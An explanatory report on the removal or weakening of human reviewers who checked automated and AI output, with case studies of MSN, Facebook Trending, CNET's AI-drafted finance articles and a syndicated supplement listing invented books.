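# What breaks when organizations remove the human reviewers who caught AI errors

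## What do human reviewers do in an automated system, and why are they removed?

A human reviewer checks what an automated system produces or decides and can change or stop the result. Examples include an editor reading a machine-written article, a moderator judging a flagged video, and a caseworker checking a benefit debt that a computer calculated. Over the past decade or so, news sites, social media platforms and government agencies have dismissed many of these reviewers or given each one more to check. Some of the software that took over their work was modern AI, but some, especially in the benefit agencies, was older and applied fixed rules.

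Several of these organizations went on to publish false stories, delete harmless posts or demand money that people did not owe. How much of this resulted from removing the reviewers depends on what the reviewers did, how completely they were removed, and how many errors they missed while they were still there.

### Where a reviewer can stand

The earliest point for human review is before anything is released, as when an editor reads every article before publication. Nothing goes out until the editor approves it, so the errors the editor catches harm nobody. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, considers this the stage where oversight can matter most, when an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. This kind of review delays publication, since every article has to wait for the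 editor.

A second reader judges an item that a machine or another person also judges, and a disagreement between them points to a possible error. Meta uses second readers to check its own statistics. According to its *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same deleted post, and a third breaks the tie if they differ. Second readers help only if they make different mistakes from the first. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms while seeing an AI's suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

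Large platforms cannot afford to use either arrangement for every post, so people review only the posts that software sends them. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as a typical case for human review, because judging it depends so much on how the people involved know each other.

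Much depends here on the rule that decides which cases reach a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that moderate content. A small second model estimates the probability that the language model's verdict is correct, and a person sees the item only if that probability falls below a threshold. The threshold with the lowest total cost, counting both reviewers' pay and uncaught errors, was near 0.5, so an item went to a person only when the language model was judged at least about as likely to be wrong as right. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a moderation company, and they priced an uncaught error by the business lost when customers leave. Harm to the person whose video the model misjudged counted only so far as it drove customers away.

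The remaining position for a human reviewer is on appeal, after a decision has taken effect and somebody has complained. If the appeal succeeds, the platform restores the post or account (reinstatement). According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. Appeals correct errors only after the damage has started, and only if someone notices and contests them, which a reader who believes a false news story will not do.

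### Three ways to remove one

The simplest way to remove reviewers is to abolish their jobs and let the software's output take effect without human review. Microsoft's replacement of editors at its news portal MSN in 2020 roughly fits this description, as do benefit agencies that let software decide people's cases alone, known as auto-adjudication.

Thinning out keeps the job but cuts the number of people doing it. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of its moderators in London. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. Roughly five million removals that quarter still needed more than the software. The percentage also excludes videos that the software missed and no moderator saw, which a larger team might have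 caught. Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

The third kind, nominal review, is harder to see from outside because the reviewers are still employed. They sign off on the output but lack the time, information or authority to catch errors in it. France's data protection authority argues that human oversight can only work if the person can fully assess what the system shows them (CNIL, 2024).

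Lack of authority was the problem in England in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades and about 40% of students got lower ones than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Police officers in Durham could overrule a software score of a suspect's risk of reoffending, but they frequently followed it. At the technology site CNET, errors in AI-written articles reached readers while editors were still reviewing the articles, so having a human reviewer may not be enough.

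An organization can end up with review in name only without dismissing anyone. If an editor has a minute to check each item and the software then triples its output, the editor has twenty seconds to check each one.

### How many errors escape

An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches the public or the person affected. The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. The two are connected by a simple formula:

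escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a system produces 10,000 items, 2% of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. These numbers are invented to illustrate how volume, error rate and review interact.

| Situation | Items | Errors made | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in place | 10,000 | 200 | 60 |
| No reviewer | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
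| Reviewer in place, output triples | 30,000 | 600 | 180 |
| No reviewer, output triples | 30,000 | 600 | 600 |

Removing the reviewer adds 140 escaped errors. Tripling the output adds 120, assuming the reviewer can keep up. Doing both adds 540, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Of those 540 errors, 280 occur only because the two changes were made together, and there is no obvious way to attribute them to one change or the other. This makes blame harder to assign, because organizations often automate in order to produce more.

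By the same formula, the software would have to cut its error rate from 2% to 0.6% to keep errors at 60 in 10,000 without the reviewer.

Meta does a similar calculation for the posts it deletes by mistake. *False Positive Volume* (2025) multiplies the number of deletions by the share that were wrong, and notes that more deletions mean more mistakes even when accuracy holds steady. Meta calculates this separately for each type of violation and adds the results. Its systems act on hundreds of millions of pieces of Facebook spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement, so a single average would mostly reflect spam.

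So far, the reviewer in the example has never blocked a sound item. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,800 sound items, review prevents 140 errors but creates 98 new ones. The total is then 158 wrong outcomes, compared with 200 without review. By this count, most of the benefit is gone, and a wrongful blocking rate of a little over 1.4% would eliminate the rest.

Human reviewers sometimes make results worse. In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), people could adjust a recommended estimate before submitting it. Their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant when the recommendation came from an algorithm.

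Adding up the two kinds of mistake treats them as equally bad, which they usually are not. Publishing a libel may lead to a court case, while delaying a sound news article for an hour is only a nuisance. In content moderation, over-enforcement means removing content or penalising people when no rule was broken, and under-enforcement means leaving up content or missing conduct that breaks a rule. Meta illustrates the tension between them with three nearly identical images: a piece of health misinformation, a screenshot of it that includes a computer's menu bar, and a copy in which two changed words make the headline true. Meta concedes that people can easily tell these apart but software has difficulty. Strict settings risk deleting the accurate version, and lax ones risk leaving the screenshot up. Removing the reviewers can therefore increase either kind of error, depending on how the organization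 has set the software.

### The case for cutting review

Volume is probably the strongest argument for removing reviewers. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) calls it impossible for thousands of reviewers to get through them all. At ten seconds an item, one billion posts would keep about 350,000 people busy for an eight-hour day. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that an organization with enough people to check every decision faithfully would not need the automation, because those people could make the decisions themselves. That is a good argument against checking everything, but not against sending people the doubtful cases.

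Another reason to remove reviewers is to save money. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) cites journalists' estimates that content moderation was an $8 billion industry in 2024 and that companies pay up to $500 million a year to a single contractor. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 1,500 videos that professional reviewers had labelled for advertisers. Every model was far cheaper than the people, and the best scored 0.91 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. These researchers also work for Zefr. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date, so the same accuracy very likely costs less today.

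When Meta announced in March that it would rely less on outside moderation contractors, it justified the change more by speed and quality than by cost (Meta, 2026). It expects the new systems to respond faster to events and apply its rules more consistently, in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also identified a hijacked account from a login in a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which would look harmless to a person. Meta ran these tests and selected the results, but they are plausible and count against assuming that the human process was better.

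The last reason for removing reviewers is that the work may harm them. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator whom Elton interviewed, lists pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm among what moderators watch. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and studied a US sample of 45 that included data labellers and tech-support workers for comparison. In each group, about 26% of the moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. The US moderators were roughly eight times as likely as the comparison workers to have a current mood disorder, but the sample is so small that this ratio is very uncertain.

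Moderators' distress only partly justifies replacing them. Gauthier and colleagues found that depression was higher among moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture, not only among those who saw more disturbing material. Employers can improve that culture without dismissing anyone. Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) reports that just over a quarter of 160 surveyed moderators had moderate to severe distress, and that a dedicated wellbeing service made a real difference.

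Automation may also leave the remaining reviewers worse off. Meta plans to have software take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should help them. But the company also ranks the queue for human review partly by severity, so a smaller team could end up with a larger share of severe cases.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a platform cuts its moderators, and a month later a newspaper finds a thousand posts that the platform wrongly deleted. That number alone proves very little about the effect of the cuts, because the platform also deleted harmless posts when it had human reviewers. To blame the cuts, one needs to know the error rate of that earlier process.

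In December 2024, more than a year before Meta announced its shift to more advanced AI, the company was removing millions of items a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. For mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The earlier error rate was probably no better than Facebook's 9% in 2026 and may have been twice as high, so someone who saw only the 2026 figure might well mistakenly blame the missing reviewers.

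Crediting the AI would be just as hasty, because in January 2025 Meta narrowed its proactive enforcement to illegal content and severe violations, which changed what it was removing. The 2024 estimate also left out large spam attacks, and Meta produced all of these numbers itself.

Error figures also change for other reasons. A bug at Meta briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Nudity on Instagram seemed to increase in the same quarter, but Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples, which changed their labelling. Violent content then rose on both platforms in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. A before-and-after comparison that spanned any of these changes could make a staffing cut look harmful when it was not.

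Organizations can also choose which earlier process to compare a new system with. Meta says it compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only once it consistently beats the company's current methods. These are different tests, because the current methods combine reviewers with older software. A new model could beat the reviewers alone but do worse than the combination if the reviewers and the older software tend to miss different things.

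## What went wrong at MSN after Microsoft replaced its editors?

MSN, the default start page of Microsoft's Edge browser, does almost no reporting of its own. Other publishers license their articles to Microsoft, which republishes them and shares the advertising revenue. MSN's editors mainly chose which of these articles to feature.

When Microsoft (2018) described the operation, it had more than 800 editors in 50 locations, and publishers sent in over 100,000 items a day. That is about 125 items a day for each editor, so the editors probably didn't read everything. Software sorted the items by topic, freshness and likely popularity and suggested photographs, and the editors then picked the top stories. This selection protected readers, because a bad article did little harm as long as no editor featured it.

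### From editors to a feed

In late May 2020 Microsoft told about 50 contractors who produced news for MSN that it would not keep them after June 30. Six weeks later it cut dozens of full-time staff, many of them senior, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Moves Away from Human Editors, Shifts to AI*, a reprint of a Seattle Times report. The total number of job losses is not public. Microsoft acknowledged only "a small number" across several departments, while the Irish Times' *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*, which reprints a Guardian story, puts the number of journalists affected in the hundreds.

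The switch from editors to software was less abrupt than the headlines suggested. A contractor quoted by Gizmodo said the site had already been semi-automated for a few months. A former employee told the Seattle Times that some editors stayed, mainly to prevent further embarrassments.

Microsoft began moving to a "personalized feed" in 2020, with an algorithm picking stories to suit each reader's interests, it told CNN's O’Sullivan and Gordon for their November 2023 report, *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news after replacing staff*. It refused to tell them how many editors still worked on MSN.

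Editors had previously chosen the top stories, but after Microsoft replaced them, a story could reach readers unless somebody noticed a problem and took it down. Problems also became harder to spot, because a personalised feed has no single front page for an editor to check.

### Errors that MSN's own software made

The first well-known failure came in early June 2020. MSN republished an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's reflections on racism and illustrated it with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, her bandmate in the British group Little Mix. Both women are mixed-race. Thirlwall complained on Instagram that people confused the two all the time.

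TechRadar's *Microsoft shows AI journalism at its worst with Little Mix debacle* quotes Microsoft's explanation of the error. MSN normally used the first photo in a publisher's article, but Microsoft was testing a feature that selected an alternate image from the same page. The feature paired a different photo with the headline, which made the headline look like a caption. If this is right, the software put a photo next to a headline about somebody else without ever trying to identify anyone, even though the error looked like a failure of face recognition.

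Nobody looked at the headline and the picture together before MSN published them. That check takes seconds, but only for someone who knows the band. Microsoft at first said only that it had replaced the image as soon as it became aware of the problem.

Microsoft had started to let software publish without the contract editors while they were still employed. Their work ran until the end of June, after the error happened, so their departure did not cause it.

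Staff told the Guardian that they could not stop the software from selecting stories. They could delete a story afterwards, but they had been warned that the software might publish it again, which left them little control over what appeared. They were also told to delete the Guardian's own report on the mistake if the software picked it up, and they had already removed other coverage of it.

The Ottawa travel guide of August 2023 is harder to classify, because Microsoft maintains that people reviewed it. The byline was "Microsoft Travel", so it was Microsoft's own article, not a partner's. It listed 15 attractions, put the Ottawa Food Bank third, and suggested going there "on an empty stomach".

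The line seems to be a garbled version of a sentence on the food bank's website, according to White-Crummey's *Microsoft pulls article recommending Ottawa Food Bank to tourists* (2023), a CBC report. The original asks readers to imagine facing life's challenges on an empty stomach, but in the guide "imagine facing it" became "consider going into it". The food bank is a warehouse that supplies other charities and does not serve the public directly. The guide also illustrated the Rideau Canal with a photo of the Rideau River, used a photo of the canal for a park in Quebec, and recommended the grass of "Parliament Hills".

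Microsoft removed the guide and at first said it was investigating how the article had got through its review process, as CBS News' *Microsoft pulls computer-generated article that recommended tourists visit the Ottawa Food Bank* reports. In a later statement, Microsoft blamed "human error", said the guide was produced by "algorithmic techniques with human review", and denied that a large language model or any AI system had generated it.

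No one has independently confirmed that anyone reviewed the guide. Microsoft did not say who the reviewer was, what they were supposed to check or how long they had. The errors are also evidence against the claim that someone reviewed it. A reviewer from elsewhere might not recognise the wrong river, but they would not need local knowledge to see that a food bank is not a tourist attraction.

Microsoft took down a string of travel articles that week, not just this one, according to a Business Insider report summarised in beSpacific's *Microsoft removed a set of bizarre travel articles made with ‘algorithmic techniques’*. A string of bad articles suggests that the reviewers were barely reading them or that there were no reviewers, whereas one careless reviewer could explain a single bad guide. Business Insider's reporter doubted the "human review" for the same reason, according to an Ars Technica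 article reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team.

Some other evidence against Microsoft is weaker than it looks. An entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, states as fact that no human reviewed the guide, but AI generated that summary and it cites no source for this. The food bank's communications manager also thought that no human editor had seen the "empty stomach" line, but she had no inside knowledge of Microsoft.

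Microsoft most likely had a review step that did very little. If so, the guide is stronger evidence of bad review than of missing reviewers, and rehiring editors into the same process might not have helped. Microsoft's denial that it used a large language model is easier to believe. Ars Technica originally thought that one had probably written the guide, but the mangled sentence looks more like the output of older software that replaces words with rough synonyms.

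The third error was a poll. In late October 2023, MSN republished a Guardian article about Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found dead at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's AI added a poll beside it asking readers whether they thought she had died by murder, accident or suicide. According to The Conversation, such polls are meant to keep readers engaged so that they respond to more advertising. Mezha.Media reports that some readers blamed the article's writers, who had nothing to do with the poll.

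Anna Bateson, the chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president to demand that the company take full responsibility for the poll. Her letter pointed out that the Guardian had already asked Microsoft not to apply experimental generative AI to its journalism. Microsoft had no check to keep polls away from stories about deaths or to ensure that its software followed a publisher's refusal.

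Microsoft conceded that a poll should not have appeared with such an article, and switched off its polls on all news articles. That was probably the right response, and it required no reviewers. The AI had added the poll to somebody else's article, so editors whose job was to choose stories would not have prevented it unless Microsoft had also asked them to check polls.

### Partners' errors that MSN selected

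In the other cases the mistake was in the article when it reached Microsoft. MSN's software only had to choose it.

In August 2023 MSN's homepage featured a false story that President Biden had fallen asleep during a moment of silence for the victims of the Maui wildfire. In October MSN republished a false report that Dean Preston, a San Francisco supervisor, had resigned after criticism from Elon Musk. O'Sullivan and Gordon point out that some of the articles came from obscure websites that few people would otherwise have noticed. Nobody with the power to stop a story had asked whether its publisher could be trusted.

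Microsoft told CNN it would address "low quality articles contributed to the feed" and work with its content partners on meeting its standards, but it did not respond to the Biden story specifically. Its wording puts the fault mainly on the contributors, although Microsoft had accepted those partners and built the system that promoted their work.

In September 2023, MSN ran an obituary of the former basketball player Brandon Hunter with the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". It also said he had played in 67 "video games", when he had played in 67 basketball games. An editor could have caught both errors without any fact-checking. Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*, by the journalism professor Charles Seife, traces the article to an obituary on a small basketball site, whose headline said "dead" instead of "useless". Seife thinks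 the changes were probably made by an "article spinner", an old kind of program that disguises plagiarism by replacing words with synonyms.

MSN had published dozens of similar articles in the same week, on subjects from football to car buying, and apparently nobody there noticed until the "useless" headline caused an outcry. MSN then removed them and declined to answer Seife's questions. Anyone who read one of the articles for ten seconds would have rejected it, so dozens could get through only if nobody was reading them. A fairly simple automatic test for garbled English might also have caught them without a human reviewer.

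A fourth case ended in court. In October 2023, a site called BNN Breaking published a story about an Irish broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct and illustrated it with a photo of Dave Fanning, a DJ who was not involved. A BNN employee said the site had used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's article, according to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database. MSN promoted the story, which was on the default homepage of Edge users in Ireland for hours.

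Fanning sued both BNN and Microsoft for defamation, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Dave Fanning sues website for using his picture in sex misconduct case*. The photo was less obviously wrong than the Hunter headline. But according to the article, the broadcaster's identity was being withheld for legal reasons, which should have made an experienced editor wonder why a recognisable face appeared above it.

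### Facebook had tried this in 2016

Microsoft could have learned from Facebook, which used to show users a list of Trending topics meant to capture the day's most discussed news. One algorithm found topics that were unusually popular, a team of editors vetted them, and a second algorithm showed the approved ones to the users most likely to be interested. In May 2016 Facebook faced accusations that the editors were politically biased. On August 26 it laid them off and gave the vetting to engineers.

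The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* compares the editors' rules with the much weaker ones that Facebook's engineers followed. The editors had to verify each topic independently, and could reject the article chosen to represent it if it was biased, clickbait or irrelevant. The engineers had to accept any topic that enough recent articles or posts mentioned, whatever the source, and they did not vet the articles. Almost at once, a hoax about the television presenter Megyn Kelly appeared in Trending. Facebook said the topic had met the conditions for acceptance because enough relevant articles were about it.

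The Washington Post then watched Trending on four accounts during working hours from August 31 to September 22. It found five stories that were indisputably fake and three that were profoundly inaccurate, or about one every two working days. They included a satirical sports story and a tabloid claim that the September 11 attacks were a "controlled demolition". The total was probably higher, since Facebook personalised the list and the Post checked only four accounts for part of each day.

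No equivalent count exists for the weeks before the dismissals, so even this audit cannot show how much worse Trending had become. The link to the change in review is still fairly convincing, because the old rules required checks that these stories would have failed. But Facebook still had people in the process. It replaced the editors and lowered the standard at the same time, and under the engineers' rules the dismissed editors would also have had to approve the Kelly hoax.

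### Would the old editors have prevented these errors?

Several former MSN editors told CNN that articles from low-quality sites would not have been featured prominently without the AI. Ryn Pfeuffer, a contractor whose whole team lost its jobs in May 2020, was appalled by the partisan sites she saw on the homepage in 2023 and said her team would never have promoted them. Some scepticism is reasonable, because Microsoft had dismissed these editors and they were judging their replacement. But they knew how the selection worked, and their account fits the Washington Post's description of Trending.

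Another former editor's account weakens the case more, at least for the Little Mix error. Bryan Joiner, who put together the MSN Money section every morning, wrote about losing the job in Vice's *The Robots Microsoft Assigned to Do My Job Can't Do It*. Joiner admits making the same kind of mistake "more times than I can count", and usually catching it before anyone complained. Joiner thinks that before the automation, the public would have missed the Little Mix error 99 times out of 100. It became news because the Guardian had reported the layoffs days earlier.

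Once journalists knew that software was running MSN, they covered its errors as stories about AI, when the same error by an editor in 2018 would have led to an ordinary correction. Reported failures like the ones in this list could therefore become more common even if MSN was not making more errors.

Newsrooms with human staff also mistake one person for another. In early 2020 the BBC's parliamentary channel captioned the MP Marsha de Cordova with the name of another Black MP, Dawn Butler. The channel apologized and admitted that it sometimes misidentified MPs as they stood up to speak, according to LBC. The Evening Standard then reported on the mistake with a photo of a third MP, Bell Ribeiro-Addy, in place of de Cordova, because the picture agency Getty Images had captioned it wrongly (iMediaEthics' *3 News Outlets Misidentify Black politicians*). Days before the BBC channel's error, the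 BBC had confused the basketball players Kobe Bryant and LeBron James in its coverage of Bryant's death, according to Bustle.

So the wrong photo of a singer is poor evidence that removing editors made MSN worse. But the BBC corrected its caption on screen immediately, whereas MSN's staff had to worry that software would undo their deletions.

MSN also had problems before Microsoft replaced its editors. Joiner describes a "skeleton staff" running a section that received more than six billion hits a year in America alone. Some of the financial publishers that supplied it turned out to have carried articles by writers paid to promote particular shares, although Joiner does not say whether MSN featured any of those articles. Techdirt's *Microsoft’s Use Of ‘AI’ In Journalism Has Been An Irresponsible Mess* argues that MSN had been sliding towards clickbait for years before language models arrived.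 If so, Microsoft's commercial priorities might have produced many of the partisan headlines even if the editors had stayed.

The amount of material may also have grown. In 2018 it was 100,000 items a day. By 2023 Microsoft was describing "hundreds of thousands" of items from partners, according to Engadget's *Microsoft retracts AI-written article advising tourists to visit a food bank*. The two figures may not cover the same length of time, but if the volume did rise, that alone would have let more errors through.

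No error rate for the earlier MSN is public, so each case has to be judged separately. The dozens of spun articles are the best evidence that losing the editors did harm, since it is very hard to imagine a person choosing even one of them. The editors would probably have rejected the false stories about Biden and Preston too, because they say screening out unreliable sources was a large part of their job. It is less clear that they would have caught Fanning's photo, which was plausible at a glance.

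### How MSN works now

In 2026, MSN relies on both software and people. Microsoft's *MSN feedback frequently asked questions*, as of September, describes a feed that adapts to what each reader does and selects but still prominently shows everyone the news that editors consider important. The articles come from thousands of publishers, and Microsoft's content teams and algorithms usually do not alter them. A content team reads all reader feedback, and if Microsoft finds a significant error, it notifies the publisher and asks for a correction.

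The rest of the feed seems to be published largely automatically. Microsoft's August 2026 instructions on image rights explain how publishers should label pictures so that "auto-publishing" works, and Microsoft assumes that a publisher has the rights to an image unless the publisher says otherwise. Editors still choose some of what readers see, but for much of the rest, a person may look at an article only after a reader complains about it. Microsoft has not disclosed how many editors it employs for this, or how often the feed carries something false.

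## Why did errors reach readers at CNET, where editors were still reviewing?

MSN probably published its worst articles without a human reading them first. CNET kept its editors and told the public that an editor had checked every article its AI drafted, but it still had to correct more than half of those articles.

### A quiet trial

The trial began in November 2022 at CNET Money, the team that covers personal finance. An AI tool drafted basic explainers such as "What Is Compound Interest?". CNET's owner, Red Ventures, had built the tool, which was apparently a language model. CNET said little about it except that it was not ChatGPT. CNET also used older template software that put each day's mortgage rates into near-identical stories, much as the Associated Press automates its company earnings reports.

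By CNET's own account, editors outlined each story, then expanded and edited the AI's draft. They could also choose which websites the tool drew on, according to The Verge's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* (2023). The pace was not especially fast either. Candid.Technology's *CNET is publishing AI-generated articles* counted 73 articles dated between November 11 and January 9, or a little over one a day. The final total of 77 was about 1% of what CNET published in the period.

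*CNET is using AI to write stories* (Roush, 2023) noted that the byline was "CNET Money Staff" and that readers had to click on it to learn that automation was involved. Current and former CNET employees told The Verge that they also sometimes could not tell whether a colleague or the software had written a story.

Online marketer Gael Breton noticed the articles and posted about them on Twitter, and the news site Futurism reported on them in January 2023. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, responded in a post that an editor "with topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every article. The post mentioned the compound interest explainer as an example, and Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) then pointed out three basic errors in it.

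CNET corrected the article and put a warning on nearly all its other AI articles. On January 20 the site's leaders told staff they were pausing the AI stories. "We didn't do it in secret," Guglielmo told them. "We did it quietly."

### What the audit found

CNET then audited the articles. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* points out that CNET did not publish a total, so the usual figure of 41 corrected articles out of 77 comes from press reports, including The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* and Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. CNET said that a small number of articles needed substantial correction. Others had minor problems, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague wording. In some correction notes, CNET said it had replaced "phrases that were not entirely original".

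At least one problem escaped review in 41 of the 77 articles. We can't work out the editors' catch rate from that figure, because CNET has not said how many errors they fixed before publication. The editors could have ended up with 41 corrections after removing nine in ten errors from terrible drafts or after barely touching fairly good ones.

The audit also has no baseline, because CNET did not publish a similar audit of explainers written by people. A determined search of any 77 articles would probably find some vague sentences and a few transposed numbers. The compound interest article is harder to explain away, because Gizmodo listed at least five significant inaccuracies in it.

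### How $300 became $10,300

The best-known error concerned a saver who deposits $10,000 in an account that pays 3% interest, compounded annually. The standard formula for compound interest gives the balance at the end:

balance = deposit × (1 + rate ÷ n)^(n × years)

Here n is the number of times a year that the bank adds interest. If it adds interest once a year, the balance after one year is $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. Subtracting the original $10,000 gives the saver's earnings, $300. The article left out the subtraction and told readers they would earn $10,300, a return of 103% instead of 3%.

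The article made a second, similar error when it told readers they would pay "a flat $1,000" in interest every year on a $25,000 car loan at 4%. That is 4% of the full $25,000, but borrowers pay interest only on what they still owe, which shrinks with each payment. On a five-year loan with monthly payments, the interest would be about $916 in the first year and about $2,600 in total, compared with $5,000 at a flat $1,000 a year.

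The third error, which involved no arithmetic, was the article's claim that a one-year certificate of deposit (a savings product that ties up money for a fixed period) compounds only once, at the end. Futurism quickly found one at Chase that compounded daily and another at Capital One that compounded monthly.

An editor could have caught the first of these mistakes by reading slowly, since money earning 3% doesn't double in a year. The editor needed to know how lenders charge interest to catch the loan error, and to check some banks' terms to catch the certificate error.

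Copied phrases were a different problem, because an editor cannot detect them by reading only the draft. Futurism's *CNET's AI Journalist Appears to Have Committed Extensive Plagiarism* (2023) compared CNET's advice that overdraft fees "don't have to be a common consequence" with an earlier Forbes Advisor article, which said such fees "need not be the norm". To find the similarity, someone had to compare the two texts or run software that did.

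### Why might an editor let this through?

No editor who approved one of these articles has explained publicly what happened, so most explanations are inferences.

CNET partly explained the copying by saying that, in a handful of stories, either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the borrowed sentences. Futurism's *News Site Admits AI Journalist Plagiarized and Made Stuff Up* (2023) took this as blaming the editor, but CNET had also said the software might be at fault. On the factual errors, a spokesperson told Futurism only that "humans make mistakes, too".

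Dozens of people at CNET lost their jobs in 2022, including members of the copy team, according to The Verge. *Leaked Messages Show How CNET's Parent Company Really Sees AI-Generated Content* quotes a former Red Ventures employee who described "fewer employees expected to produce more content." A link between the cuts and the errors is plausible but unproven, because it is not clear that the people who left would have read the AI articles or that the editors who did read them were short of time.

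The other explanations are about how an AI draft looks to an editor. A weak human writer's clumsy sentences or muddled structure tend to warn an editor, but the AI's mistakes came in the same confident prose as everything else. The $10,300 figure was also the correct answer to a slightly different question, so an editor who checked it with a calculator would have got the same number and accepted it.

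Perhaps more importantly, nobody had done any reporting. When a reporter hands in a story, the editor can ask where a figure came from, and the reporter can check their notes or call the bank again. CNET's editors had their own outline and a machine-generated draft. To check every claim, they would have had to research the article from scratch, which would have taken much of the time the tool was meant to save.

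Futurism also suggested that editors faced with "a deluge" of AI explainers might lose focus, as people behind the wheel of a self-driving car tend to when they have nothing to do. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It may well have contributed to the errors, but one article a day is not a deluge, and Futurism offered no evidence about how these editors worked.

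A case from book publishing fits the explanation about missing reporting better. *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 faulty quotations, some of them invented by AI. Editors can improve a sentence many times without checking whether the person quoted in it said those words.

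CNET's review was probably closest to nominal review. The editors had the authority to change anything, but they seem to have lacked the information to spot some of the errors, and how much time they had is unknown. Red Ventures later improved its plagiarism checking and added scores for quality and "AI likeness", according to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*. The likeness score was meant to keep articles from being flagged as AI-written, which doesn't make them more accurate. CNET's plan to attach citations and links to data points looks more useful, because editors could check the data against its sources.

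### The reading list that nobody checked

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer supplement called "Heat Index" that recommended 15 books. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reports that the first 10 did not exist, starting with *Tidewater Dreams*, a climate novel attributed to Isabel Allende.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to compile the list and had not checked the result. He was working for King Features, a syndicate owned by the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. The supplement also quoted a Cornell University food anthropologist who does not seem to exist. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) covers the list and the supplement's other articles.

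Anyone who searched for the titles online would have found the problem within minutes, but nobody at the Sun-Times was responsible for checking them. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the paper's circulation department bought the supplement to save money. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, who said the company had never reviewed inserts from King Features because "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process".

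It is unclear whether King Features had such a process. Bauder (2025), in *Fictional fiction*, could not establish who there was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work. King Features dropped Buscaglia, saying that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that he had not disclosed doing so. The policy did not help because apparently nobody checked whether he was following it.

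The Sun-Times newsroom had not reviewed these inserts for years, even before the paper's recent 20% cut to its editorial staff, so a full staff would very likely have printed the same list. A book blogger noticed the invented titles on May 19, four days after the Inquirer's edition came out.

Both papers removed the supplement from their digital editions. The Sun-Times now requires a standards team to review licensed material, and it labels where that material comes from. The Inquirer's editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's policies and said the Inquirer was looking at better vetting, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such failures in the trade publication Press Gazette.

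Sports Illustrated had a similar problem with a supplier in 2023, when it ran product reviews under the names of authors who did not exist. Its publisher, the Arena Group, was relying on the word of the supplier, AdVon Commerce, which it said had given assurances that people wrote and edited all the articles. Sources told Futurism that AI had generated some of them.

### Politico's AI went around the editors

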